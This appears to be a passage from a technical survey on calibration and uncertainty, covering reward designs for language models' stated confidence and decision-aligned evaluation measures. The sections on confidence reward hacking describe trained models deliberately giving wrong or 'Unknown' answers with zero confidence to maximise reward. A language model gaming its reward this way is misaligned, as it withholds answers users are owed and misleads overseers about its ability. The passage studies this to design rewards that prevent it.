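Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, use "joint" in a different sense. They argue that a model should estimate the joint distribution of an input and its label,

p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x),

instead of only the probability of the label given the input. The extra factor p(x) measures how plausible the input is under the training distribution. Without it, all members of an ensemble can be confident about an image unlike anything they were trained on, and their agreement looks like knowledge. Joint forecasts of several labels have the same gap, since they too take the inputs as given.

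In an ensemble of M equally weighted members, disagreement can add at most ln M to the entropy of the forecast, however unusual the input. For five members, the limit is 1.61 nats.

Aldomà and colleagues trained five networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on a mixture of 80% CIFAR-10 images and 20% photographs of house numbers. They rejected the most uncertain images first and measured accuracy on the rest. Epistemic uncertainty gave the worst results, behind estimated noise and confidence in the top answer. Multiplying that confidence by the true input density worked much better, but the true density is unknown in practice and hard to estimate. Image-generating models sometimes assign higher density to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones.

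The proposal also doesn't solve the problem of the two coins. Aldomà and colleagues acknowledge that one can't tell from a low p(x, y) whether the cause is an unusual input, noise in the label or a lack of knowledge about it.

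## Language models rewarded for stating calibrated confidence

The classifiers in earlier sections give a probability to every possible label. A language model that answers open questions can't list every possible answer, but it can write a number after the one it chooses, such as "confidence 0.8". Researchers call this number verbalized confidence, and they often use reinforcement learning to train models to state it. The model writes several responses to each question, a program gives each response a score (the reward), and training makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. A model can therefore raise its score by changing either its stated confidence or its answer.

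Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, usually earn 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Under this reward a wild guess costs nothing, and neither does false certainty. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a penalty for badly stated confidence. Their reward for an answer with stated confidence q is

reward = y − (q − y)²,

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The part they subtract is the Brier score of the stated confidence. With a confidence of 0.9, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one earns −0.81. With a confidence of 0.5, the rewards are 0.75 and −0.25. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards.

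Suppose an answer has a chance p of being right. By the identity for the Brier score given at the start of the report, the expected reward is

p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)².

The first term on the right depends only on the answer, and the second is zero when the model states the true chance that the answer is right. So the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating that chance.

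### What RLCR improved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions adapted from HotpotQA, where each answer depends on two of the supplied paragraphs. They removed one of these paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the remaining text often lacked the evidence needed for a confident answer. The table gives results on held-out HotpotQA questions and averages over six other datasets, which cover trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

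| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | AUROC | Brier score | ECE | Accuracy, other datasets | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, then Brier reward on the confidence | 62.0% | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 52.8% | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Correctness reward, plus a second model that predicts confidence | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
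| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

With the plain correctness reward, the model reported near-100% confidence on almost every answer. Its Brier score and ECE both equal its error rate of 0.37, as they would if its confidence were always 100%.

RLCR lowered ECE to 0.03, while accuracy fell by about one percentage point. The Brier score fell from 0.37 to 0.21, mostly because the model was no longer falsely certain. A model that is right 62.1% of the time and always gives a confidence of 0.621 would have a Brier score of 0.235, so telling right answers from wrong ones accounts for only about 0.025 of the fall.

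The version that learned confidence in a second stage shows what ECE misses. Damani and colleagues started with the model trained on the correctness reward, then applied a Brier reward only to the text in which it assesses its answer and states a confidence. ECE fell from 0.37 to 0.08, but AUROC rose only from 0.50 to 0.53. A constant confidence of 62% would give the same Brier score, 0.24, so this model had learned little more than its own average accuracy, like the image classifiers that gave every picture the same confidence. Using the average probability of the answer's own tokens (words or pieces of words) as the confidence had the opposite fault. AUROC was 0.72, the highest of any method on HotpotQA, but ECE was 0.36.

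On unfamiliar datasets, RLCR had the lowest ECE of all the methods, but at 0.21 it was still high. A single test can mislead. For example, on CommonsenseQA, one of these datasets, the correctness-only model looked well calibrated by coincidence, because it always states a confidence between 85% and 100% and all the methods were right on roughly 90% of the questions.

Damani and colleagues also checked whether a model's confidences were consistent with each other. They sampled several answers to the same question, averaged the confidence given to each distinct answer, and added up the averages. If only one answer can be right, the total should not exceed 1. For RLCR, the totals were close to 1 on HotpotQA but often exceeded 1 on unfamiliar datasets, which means the model put high confidence in contradictory answers. The reward scores each response separately, so it cannot penalise this inconsistency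 directly.

A second set of experiments used 15,000 mathematics problems for training. One version of the model first imitated 500 written assessments of uncertainty from a stronger model. It had the best calibration both on mathematics and elsewhere, but its accuracy outside mathematics was only 43.8%, compared with 52.5% under the correctness reward. The model often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number in the space for the answer. A one-line warning in the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%. Calibration scores would not have revealed this fault, because a model can still score well by stating low confidence in a wrong answer that it had no reason to give.

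### Why stated confidence stays concentrated

Reinforcement learning trains a model only on the responses it samples. If the model never states a confidence of 0.3, training can't reinforce that value, even when it would have earned more. Wang, Luo and colleagues (*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, 2026) sampled ten responses per question from three current models before any such training. In all three, most of the stated confidences fell on a few high values, and wrong answers got the same high values as right ones. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 0.5.

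They then trained one of the models, Qwen3-8B, on about 37,000 mathematics problems with the RLCR reward, and repeated the experiment with two other confidence rewards. Across the three rewards, ECE fell from 23.8–25.8% to 7.8–14.2%, but AUROC also fell, from 70.8–73.5% to 64.1–68.0%. The models had mainly learned to shift their stated confidence among a few common values until its average matched their accuracy.

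On harder problems, the trained model's confidence fell much less than its success rate. Its success rate fell by 39.1 percentage points, from 90.80% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, to 51.75% on the more difficult MinervaMath, while its mean confidence fell by only 9.7 points.

The benchmark results, however, look better than the training curves. Averaged over eight mathematics benchmarks, the finished RLCR model's AUROC was 82.4%, compared with 71.9% for the untrained model, although on MinervaMath it rose only from 60.8% to 61.6%. The training curves may look worse because training kept only questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, which removes the easiest and hardest cases.

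Wang and colleagues explain the concentration with the formula for how training changes the odds of each confidence value. Let π be the probability that the model states a particular value, u the expected reward for stating it, and J the model's average expected reward over all values. The gradient on that value's logit is

π × (u − J).

A confidence value that the model rarely states has a small π, so training hardly raises its probability, even if it would earn much more than the usual values. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model says 0.9 in 99% of its responses and 0.3 in the other 1%. The expected Brier penalty is 0.57 for saying 0.9 and 0.21 for saying 0.3. The gradient on 0.3 is about 0.0036, but it would be 0.09, or 25 times as large, if the model chose the two values equally often. A rare value is also often missing from the sampled responses. With eight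 responses per question, as in these runs, a value with a probability of 1% is absent from the whole group 92% of the time.

A model that never states confidence near an answer's true chance of being right also incurs a minimum added penalty in its expected Brier score. If its stated confidence is never below 0.8 and an answer has a 40% chance of being right, the expected penalty is at least (0.8 − 0.4)² = 0.16 higher than if it had stated 0.4.

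According to this argument, learning will be slow but may still succeed, and the starting model matters. Damani and colleagues started from a Qwen2.5 model with no earlier training as an assistant, and after RLCR its stated confidence covered the whole range from 0 to 1. When they repeated the HotpotQA experiment with Qwen3-8B, ECE fell only from 0.36 to 0.23, and AUROC reached only 0.58. These results fit the explanation based on concentrated confidence, although the two models differ in many other ways.

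### CalibSFT: broader confidence before reinforcement learning

Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example responses before reinforcement learning begins. They build the examples as follows:

1. Sample 50 responses to each question from the model itself and compute the share that are right.
2. Replace the confidence in each response with the average of this share and the response's own result, coded as 1 or 0.
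3. Keep the same number of responses for each confidence value from low to high.
4. Train the model to imitate the confidence in all these responses, but the reasoning and answer only in the right ones.

If 20 of the 50 responses to a question are right, the right ones get a confidence of 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.7 and the wrong ones get 0.2. The average over all 50 is 0.4, the success rate, so the mixture keeps the confidence calibrated for each question while separating right responses from wrong ones. The weights are equal because, with more weight on the success rate, a right response to a hard question could get a lower confidence than a wrong response to an easy one.

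Keeping equal numbers of responses for each confidence value changes the mix of responses, so the guarantee about averages no longer holds exactly. Without this step, however, 61% of the assigned confidences would be exactly 0 or 1, and the model would swap one narrow set of values for another. In a comparison before reinforcement learning, the balanced version had slightly worse AUROC (79.9% against 81.7%) and Brier score (0.173 against 0.166) than the unbalanced one but used a much wider range of values.

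The next table gives averages over eight mathematics benchmarks and eight general ones, which the training data did not cover.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Success rate, mathematics | AUROC | ECE | Success rate, general | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 71.9% | 34.4% | 45.4% | 65.7% | 46.9% |
| CalibSFT only | 58.5% | 79.9% | 14.2% | 46.4% | 61.2% | 25.5% |
| RLCR only | 65.3% | 82.4% | 14.5% | 44.0% | 69.4% | 31.2% |
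| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 86.3% | 8.6% | 45.7% | 71.3% | 18.2% |

Compared with RLCR alone, the combination improved both AUROC and ECE, and the improvement held up over three repeated runs. On MinervaMath, AUROC rose from 61.6% to 73.0% and ECE fell from 23.1% to 12.0%. The model also spread its confidence over many more values. On mathematics, the effective number of values, which discounts rare ones, rose from about 7 to 49.

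Supervised fine-tuning alone was less reliable. It nearly halved ECE on the general benchmarks but made AUROC worse than in the untrained model. It also raised ECE from 3.4% to 30.6% on GSM8K, a set of school math problems that the model gets right 94% of the time, because the model had learned to doubt easy answers. Reinforcement learning then brought ECE down to 2.8%. These averages don't establish that broader exploration caused the improvement, since CalibSFT also gives the model better confidence to start with.

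### When a deliberately wrong answer pays

If the reward contains only the Brier score, a model can earn more by deliberately answering wrong. An answer with a 70% chance of being right, given with 70% confidence, earns −0.7 × 0.3 = −0.21 on average. A deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence earns 0, the highest possible score. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*.

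Adding 1 for a right answer gives the RLCR reward and raises the honest model's expected reward from −0.21 to 0.49. In general, that expected reward is p², which is never below 0, so a model never gains by giving a wrong answer on purpose. But a bonus of 1 is too small for some proper scoring rules. With log loss, the reward is 1 + ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, and the penalty can outweigh the bonus. The same happens if the Brier penalty is doubled. The table shows an honest model's expected reward under four reward schemes, compared with 0 for a deliberately wrong answer.

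| Chance of being right | Brier only | Brier plus 1 (RLCR) | Double Brier plus 1 | Log loss plus 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

With log loss plus 1, answering wrongly on purpose gives a higher expected reward whenever the chance of success is below about 0.65. With the double Brier penalty, the threshold is 0.5. A model that exploits this would be perfectly calibrated, since it always answers wrongly and states zero confidence.

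### Three conditions that remove the incentive

Tan and colleagues consider any reward that pays f(c) for a right answer with confidence c and g(c) for a wrong one. They call such a reward non-hackable if it meets three conditions:

- **Interpretability:** f rises with confidence and g falls.
- **Proper scoring:** whatever the true chance of being right, stating it gives the highest expected reward.
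- **Best effort:** the expected reward of an honest model rises with its chance of being right.

Proper scoring provably implies interpretability. A proper reward meets the best-effort condition exactly when a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at every confidence. This is because the expected reward for honest reporting changes with p, the chance of being right, at the rate f(p) − g(p), where f and g are the rewards for right and wrong answers. For RLCR the difference is 2p, which is never negative. For log loss plus 1 for a right answer, it is 1 + ln(p/(1 − p)), which is negative below about 0.27. The expected reward therefore starts at zero, falls until p reaches about 0.27, then rises and returns to zero at about 0.65.

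Damani and colleagues proved that a fixed bonus for correctness can work with any scoring rule whose penalty for a right answer exceeds its penalty for a wrong one by a bounded amount. Tan and colleagues extend this result to bonuses that vary with confidence. They also connect it to a proposal by Kalai and colleagues for quizzes in which a right answer earns 1, declining to answer earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −t/(1 − t). Answering then has a positive expected score only if the chance of being right is above t.

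A stated confidence of c can be read as a decision to answer every quiz with t below c and decline the rest. If each quiz has weight 2(1 − t), a right answer earns 2c − c² in total and a wrong one earns −c², which is exactly the RLCR reward. An honest model answers only the quizzes with a positive expected reward, so its expected total can't be negative. Other positive weights give other non-hackable rewards.

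Rewards that satisfy the conditions can still push a model towards overconfidence or underconfidence when training is imperfect. RLCR penalises confidence that is 0.2 too high as much as confidence that is 0.2 too low. Weighting all the quizzes equally gives a reward that penalises overconfidence more, and Tan and colleagues also designed rewards that penalise underconfidence more. In most of their experiments, the trained models tended towards the error that their reward penalised less.

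### Hacking in actual training runs

Damani and colleagues observed the predicted collapse when they trained a model's entire response on a Brier reward alone. The model answered 63% of HotpotQA questions correctly before this training. Afterward, its accuracy was 0, and it wrote empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0. Its Brier score and ECE were both a perfect 0. AUROC could not be computed because there were no right answers to compare with the wrong ones.

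Their results for log loss plus 1 were mixed. In an artificial task, the model was given up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next one. The chance of success was usually so low that an honest answer earned less reward than an invalid one with a confidence of 0, and the model learned to give the latter nearly every time. With the RLCR reward, it was right 34.4% of the time. On HotpotQA, however, log loss plus 1 showed no sign of hacking, and accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for RLCR.

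Tan and colleagues found hacking on ordinary datasets with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B. They trained it on two mathematics datasets (BigMath and the harder DeepMath-103K), on HotpotQA, and on a modified HotpotQA with two paragraphs removed from each question. Easy questions keep both of the paragraphs they need, medium questions keep one, and hard questions keep neither. When the reward was a Brier score or log loss alone, accuracy was at most 0.03% on every dataset. The table gives accuracy under the other rewards.

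| Dataset | Correctness only | Brier plus 1 (RLCR) | Double Brier plus 1 | Log loss plus 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigMath, easy | 95.4% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 93.9% |
| BigMath, hard | 32.3% | 31.2% | 31.9% | 27.5% |
| DeepMath, easy | 53.1% | 51.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepMath, hard | 41.9% | 39.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Modified HotpotQA, easy | 62.7% | 63.2% | 53.0% | 20.2% |
| Modified HotpotQA, medium | 42.5% | 41.8% | 23.2% | 6.2% |
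| Modified HotpotQA, hard | 21.0% | 20.3% | 9.6% | 2.0% |
| HotpotQA | 65.7% | 65.0% | 65.1% | 64.7% |

On the modified HotpotQA, the model gave up more often on hard questions. Under the double Brier penalty, it lost 16% of its correct answers on easy questions and 54% on hard ones. It lost more under log loss at every difficulty level, as expected from the higher threshold of 0.65. Some of the hacked responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

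The incentive to hack doesn't fully predict where hacking appears, because a model may not learn an exploit, or may use it even where honest answers would earn more reward. On hard BigMath problems, the model usually had no reward incentive to answer honestly under either of the hackable rewards, yet accuracy hardly changed under one and fell by about 5 points under the other. On DeepMath, the model stopped giving any right answers, although it should still have earned more reward by correctly answering the problems it could solve reliably.

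A user might welcome "Unknown" when the necessary paragraphs are missing. Tan and colleagues acknowledge this and show how to shift a non-hackable reward so that it favors giving up only below a chosen threshold. But under log loss plus 1, the model also lost two-thirds of its right answers to questions with all the necessary paragraphs.

Tan and colleagues solved the problem by multiplying the log loss by about 0.19. At that strength, the threshold for best effort is below the lowest confidence the model could express, and accuracy stayed close to that under the correctness reward on all four datasets. But non-hackable rewards can still reduce accuracy. The reward that weights all the quizzes equally meets all three conditions, but its accuracy on easy DeepMath problems was only 33.1%, compared with 53.1% for the correctness reward.

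Overall accuracy can hide selective hacking, because the average may still go up when a model improves on easy questions but abandons hard ones. Splitting accuracy by difficulty, as in the table, is therefore a better check than the average alone.

### Rewards for ranking

The Brier penalty in RLCR already rewards some ranking through its refinement term. But a model that starts out overconfident gains more at first by lowering its confidence on every answer, and the concentration that Wang and colleagues describe can then keep it from improving much more.

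A more direct approach rewards the ranking itself. According to Tan and colleagues, Luo and colleagues proposed such a reward in 2026. It optimises the area under the risk–coverage curve, the same average error rate among accepted answers that Zhu and colleagues measured for image classifiers. Like AUROC, this measure depends only on the order of the confidences, so someone who trains on it has to check calibration separately. Tan and colleagues also point out that the reward is not a proper score, so it doesn't necessarily encourage calibration.

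CalibSFT combines the two goals in its training examples instead of the reward. Wang and colleagues tested it with RLCR and four other methods, none of which has AUROC in its reward:

- **ReDoubt** first trains the model to answer correctly and then trains its confidence with a log score, which has a limit on the penalty.
- **DCPO** rewards correctness and penalises the absolute gap between the stated confidence and a smoothed measure of accuracy.
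- **CoCA** also trains answers and confidence together.
- **C3RL** compares the stated confidence, a digit from 0 to 9, with a reference accuracy.

| Method | ECE | AUROC | ECE after CalibSFT | AUROC after CalibSFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 14.5% | 82.4% | 8.6% | 86.3% |
| ReDoubt | 16.9% | 81.1% | 14.3% | 87.0% |
| CoCA | 20.0% | 80.7% | 18.5% | 85.6% |
| DCPO | 12.2% | 78.2% | 10.4% | 85.1% |
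| C3RL | 28.1% | 68.4% | 14.4% | 79.7% |

Averaged over the eight mathematics benchmarks, DCPO had the lowest ECE of the methods without CalibSFT but only the fourth-best AUROC. C3RL lowered average ECE from the untrained model's 34.4% but also lowered average AUROC, from 71.9% to 68.4%. CalibSFT improved both averages for every method, although ECE fell in only 61 of the 80 combinations of method and benchmark.

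One of the exceptions is DROP, a reading test with questions that require counting or arithmetic. DCPO alone had an ECE of 2.3% and an AUROC of 59.3% on it. With CalibSFT, ECE rose to 13.6% and AUROC to 75.9%. The Brier score, which is a proper score, also got worse, from 0.133 to 0.165. DCPO alone therefore did better on both ECE and the Brier score, even though its confidence was less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Recalibration on similar questions could correct the high ECE of the model with CalibSFT, but not the low AUROC of DCPO alone.

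The three studies differ in what they measured outside the reward. Damani and colleagues rewarded accuracy and the Brier score, and separately checked ECE, AUROC and performance on unfamiliar datasets. Tan and colleagues varied the reward and measured ECE and AUROC, but they tested each model on new questions from the dataset it had trained on, so their results provide little evidence about unfamiliar tasks. Wang and colleagues measured ECE and AUROC on familiar and unfamiliar kinds of question, and found the largest remaining errors on the unfamiliar ones. On WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, the model trained with both CalibSFT and RLCR was right 24.6% of the time and still had an ECE of 36.3%.

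## Wind-power bids and other decisions made from forecasts

Most people who use a forecast have to act on it. A doctor decides whether to treat, a bank whether to lend, and a wind farm operator how much electricity to sell a day ahead. Researchers who compare forecasting models often don't know which decisions the models will be used for, so they rank them by a general score such as NLL or ECE. The top-ranked model may still lead to worse decisions than a lower-ranked one, because the score weights mistakes differently than the people affected by them would.

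### Proper scores as averages over decisions

The simplest decision is whether to act or do nothing. Suppose a false alarm (acting when the event doesn't happen) causes a loss of c, a miss causes a loss of 1 − c, and right decisions cause no loss. If the event has probability p, the expected loss is (1 − p)c from acting and p(1 − c) from doing nothing. Acting has the smaller expected loss when p is above the threshold c. If a miss causes nine times the loss of a false alarm, c is 0.1.

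Under mild conditions, every proper score for a yes-or-no outcome is a weighted sum of these costs over all thresholds:

score = ∫₀¹ (cost at threshold c) × w(c) dc.

Shuford and colleagues first studied this representation in 1966, and Schervish generalised it in 1989, according to *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (Reid and Williamson, 2009). For NLL, the weight w(c) is 1/(c(1 − c)), which grows without limit as c approaches 0 or 1. For the Brier score, the weight is 2 at every threshold. The error rate (1 − accuracy) puts all its weight on c = 0.5, where both kinds of mistake count equally.

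To check the weights, suppose the forecast is f and the event happens. Everyone with a threshold c above f misses it and loses 1 − c. With a weight of 2, these losses integrate to (1 − f)², the Brier score. With the NLL weight, the factor 1 − c cancels, leaving the integral of 1/c from f to 1, which is −log f.

This explains why forecaster B, who exaggerates 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.99 and 0.01, had a better Brier score but a worse NLL than the less informed forecaster who correctly states 0.85 or 0.15. B's forecasts lead to better decisions at thresholds between 0.1 and 0.9. The other forecaster's lead to better decisions between 0.01 and 0.1 and between 0.9 and 0.99. At more extreme thresholds, both lead to the same decisions. Between 0.01 and 0.99, the Brier score puts 82% of its weight on the middle range, where B is better, while NLL puts 48% there. Both rankings are valid, but for someone with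 a threshold of 0.05, the Brier score favors the forecaster whose forecasts lead to worse decisions.

### A medical example

Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, compare two tests for a condition that affects 20% of patients, using the example of cancer surgery. Missing a spread to the lymph nodes leads to recurrence, while removing healthy nodes does relatively little harm. One test detects 50% of the sick patients and correctly clears 95% of the healthy ones. The other detects 95% of the sick and clears 50% of the healthy. The table counts the results for 1,000 patients. Both scores use the actual risk after each test result as the forecast.

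| | Specific test | Sensitive test |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients missed | 100 | 10 |
| False alarms | 40 | 400 |
| Risk after a positive result | 71% | 32% |
| Risk after a negative result | 11.6% | 2.4% |
| Brier score | 0.117 | 0.139 |
| NLL | 0.393 | 0.418 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 9 and a false alarm 1 | 940 | 490 |

The specific test has the better Brier score and NLL, but its mistakes do almost twice as much harm. ECE and AUROC don't distinguish the tests, because both are perfectly calibrated in this form and have an AUROC of 0.725.

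A doctor who took the specific test's probabilities literally would do slightly better than the table suggests. If her threshold for treatment were 10%, she would treat even the patients who tested negative, because their risk is 11.6%. Treating everyone costs 800, which is still far more than 490.

The sensitive test is better for thresholds between 2.4% and 20%, and the specific test is better for thresholds between 20% and 71%. The Brier score counts all thresholds equally, so it ranks the specific test higher for being better over the wider range, although few surgeons would wait for a 50% risk in this situation.

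Assel and colleagues found the same problem with miscalibrated models. Of two models with an AUROC of 0.75, one overestimated risk and the other underestimated it. The underestimating model had the better Brier score (0.154 against 0.171), but the overestimating one led to better decisions at a 10% threshold.

Hoessly (2026), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, defends the expected Brier score as a way to rank models on a given population by the squared distance between their predictions and the true risks. This distance treats overestimates and underestimates of the same size alike. If the true risk is 10%, a forecast of 0 gets a better expected score than a forecast of 25% (0.10 against 0.1125), even though many people would prefer the 25% forecast. Hoessly therefore advises researchers to add measures of calibration and clinical utility.

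### Decision curves

Medical researchers already have a standard way to do this. Decision-curve analysis, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006, computes the net benefit of a model at each threshold c:

net benefit = true positives/n − (false positives/n) × c/(1 − c).

The last factor converts false alarms into the equivalent number of detected cases. At a threshold of 10% it is 1/9, so the sensitive test has a net benefit of 0.190 − 0.400/9 = 0.146. The specific test has a net benefit of 0.096, and treating everyone has a net benefit of 0.111. A net benefit of 0.146 is equivalent to finding 146 sick patients in every 1,000 with no false alarms.

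A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, with treating everyone and treating no one as baselines. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, illustrate it with prostate biopsies. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one high-grade cancer has a threshold of 10%. Vickers and colleagues stop the curve at 20% because they consider it unreasonable to require a higher risk before a biopsy. In their invented data, a prediction model has the highest net benefit at every threshold on the curve except those below 2 or 3%, where biopsying everyone is slightly better.

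Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*, shows that a model beats treating no one if the event rate among patients above the threshold is higher than the threshold, and beats treating everyone if the rate among patients below is lower than the threshold. The specific test fails the second condition at a 10% threshold, because 11.6% of the patients it clears are sick.

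Decision curve analysis is well established. *Optimizing Clinical Decision Making with Decision Curve Analysis* reports more than 3,400 search results for it in the medical database PubMed for 2022, and notes that the TRIPOD guidelines for prediction models recommend it. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) reviews 32 measures and lists a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit among the essentials, along with AUROC, a calibration plot and a plot of the predicted probabilities for each outcome.

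### Decision-alignment

General machine-learning benchmarks have no agreed threshold. In *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026) ask which common measures would rank models correctly for some plausible mix of decisions. They call a measure decision-aligned with a family of decisions if, for some fixed weighting of those decisions (a prior), the measure always ranks two sets of predictions in the same order as their weighted average payoff, including ties.

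For decisions about one case at a time, NLL, the Brier score and accuracy pass, with the weights given above. ECE fails because its response to one forecast depends on the others. Suppose a bin contains four cases, two of which turn out to be events, and one forecast changes from 0.48 to 0.52. If the other three forecasts add up to 1.52, the bin's average moves from 0.50 to 0.51 and ECE gets worse. If they add up to 1.48, the average moves from 0.49 to 0.50 and ECE improves. The change has the same effect on the decision about that case either way. Ranking measures such as AUROC fail for a similar reason, because changing one forecast affects them only if it moves past another.

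Schneider and colleagues also consider top-k selection, picking the k most promising cases from a list. None of the usual measures is aligned with it. For example, if no case on the list is a success, every selection has zero value, but the models' scores on these measures still differ.

They call the weights behind NLL, the Brier score and accuracy "pathological". The word is fair for NLL's weights near 0 and 1, where one kind of mistake does almost no harm and the decision can be made without a forecast. It is less fair for the Brier score, which they fault only because its equal weights don't reflect costs.

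They instead choose the weights openly and compute the average cost directly, which they call a prior-weighted utility metric. For yes-or-no decisions they use a Beta(2, 10) distribution, which peaks at a threshold of 0.1. Its 5th and 95th percentiles are 0.033 and 0.364, so a miss usually costs between 1.7 and 29 times as much as a false alarm. The average cost is 0.071 for the sensitive medical test and 0.075 for the specific one, which reverses their ranking by NLL and the Brier score. Earlier, *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) proposed uneven weights for clinical use, and *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) built on the same representation.

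### Ten models on five datasets

Schneider and colleagues trained ten classifiers on five datasets and ten regression models on five others, with 100 random splits of each dataset. They ranked the models by each measure and by payoff, then compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0 means no relation. The table gives the median τ for yes-or-no decisions. AUROC here measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

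| Dataset | NLL | Brier score | ECE | AUROC | Prior-weighted metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Heart disease | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| Ionosphere | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Mushroom | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.61 | −0.38 | 0.80 |
| Sonar | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.64 |

The new metric agreed best with the payoffs on all five datasets, but it had an advantage because Schneider and colleagues drew the test costs from the same Beta distribution that defines the metric. NLL and the Brier score also agreed fairly well with the payoffs on every dataset, and on sonar NLL was only 0.07 behind the new metric. For this kind of decision, the results support using a proper score when the costs are unknown.

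The ordinary scores did worse on other tasks. In selective prediction, a regression model makes a prediction or takes a fixed penalty for abstaining. The median τ for NLL ranged from 0.81 on one dataset to −0.48 on another, while the median for the new metric for this task stayed between 0.33 and 0.92. In top-k selection with classifiers, the new metric was unreliable. It matched the payoffs perfectly on the mushroom data, but its median τ was only 0.09 on sonar and −0.11 on ionosphere. Schneider and colleagues suspect that picking the top 1% is too easy on many of these datasets to separate the models.

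They also moved the peak of the cost distribution from 0.1 to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 without changing the metric. The metric then agreed somewhat less with the payoffs, but it remained among the best measures for yes-or-no decisions.

### The wind farm

A better test uses payoffs that come from outside the metric. Schneider and colleagues took one from the electricity market, following a 2025 study by Bruninx and colleagues. By noon each day, a wind farm operator offers an amount of electricity for every hour of the next day. If the farm generates more or less than the bid, the operator settles the difference at a second price, the balancing price. The payoff for an hour is

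day-ahead price × bid + balancing price × (generation − bid).

The operator bids the expected generation plus a margin if the day-ahead price is likely to be the higher of the two, and the expected generation minus the margin otherwise. The margin is √(α − variance), where α is a preset risk limit. A bid can't fall below zero or exceed the farm's capacity.

The researchers trained their ten regression models on June to November 2024 data from the Belgian wind farm Belwind, and used them to bid in December. To see how much the results depended on particular days, they resampled the 31 days with replacement 100 times and recomputed τ each time. ECE here compares the coverage of prediction intervals with their stated levels.

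| Measure | Median τ with payoff | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| NLL | −0.16 | −0.47 to 0.25 |
| ECE | −0.24 | −0.51 to 0.12 |
| Mean squared error | 0.09 | −0.47 to 0.64 |
| AUROC for large errors | 0.07 | −0.38 to 0.56 |
| Prior-weighted metric, first version | 0.16 | −0.16 to 0.38 |
| Prior-weighted metric, second version | 0.16 | −0.11 to 0.42 |

Schneider and colleagues conclude that only their metrics have a stable positive relation with the payoff. The table doesn't support this, because every interval includes zero. A τ of 0.16 means that the metric and the payoff rank 58% of model pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. The data are consistent with both a moderately useful metric and a slightly harmful one. Similarly, the negative medians for NLL and ECE don't show that better scores lead to lower profits.

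The study shows that none of these measures, old or new, was a reliable guide to profit on this farm in this month. The intervals don't capture how results would vary between seasons or farms, because they come from redrawing days from one December. An interval for the difference between two measures' τ values, computed on the same redrawn days, would compare them more directly.

It is also unclear how much the bids depended on uncertainty estimates, if at all. The allowed range for α runs from the variance of the generation to that variance plus (capacity − expected generation)², and Schneider and colleagues set α 1% of the way up this range. If they calculated α from each model's own forecast, the variance cancels out of the margin, which becomes a tenth of the gap between expected generation and capacity. Profits would then differ between models only because their forecasts of expected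 generation differed.

### Credit approval and peer-to-peer loans

Two further studies used loans. In the credit study, a bank predicts each applicant's chance of default. A default costs the bank 75% of the credit line, and turning away a good customer loses the profit on that loan, so the threshold for rejection differs for every applicant. Averaged over two datasets, the metric for yes-or-no decisions agreed best with the bank's payoff, even though the thresholds in one dataset were far from the assumed Beta distribution.

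The peer-to-peer lending study used records from Lending Club, a platform where individuals lend to each other. A lender with a budget of 15,000 picks the loans with the highest predicted chance of repayment until the money runs out. The payoff is the return on repaid loans minus the money lost on the others. The metric for top-k selection came second among the measures in this study.

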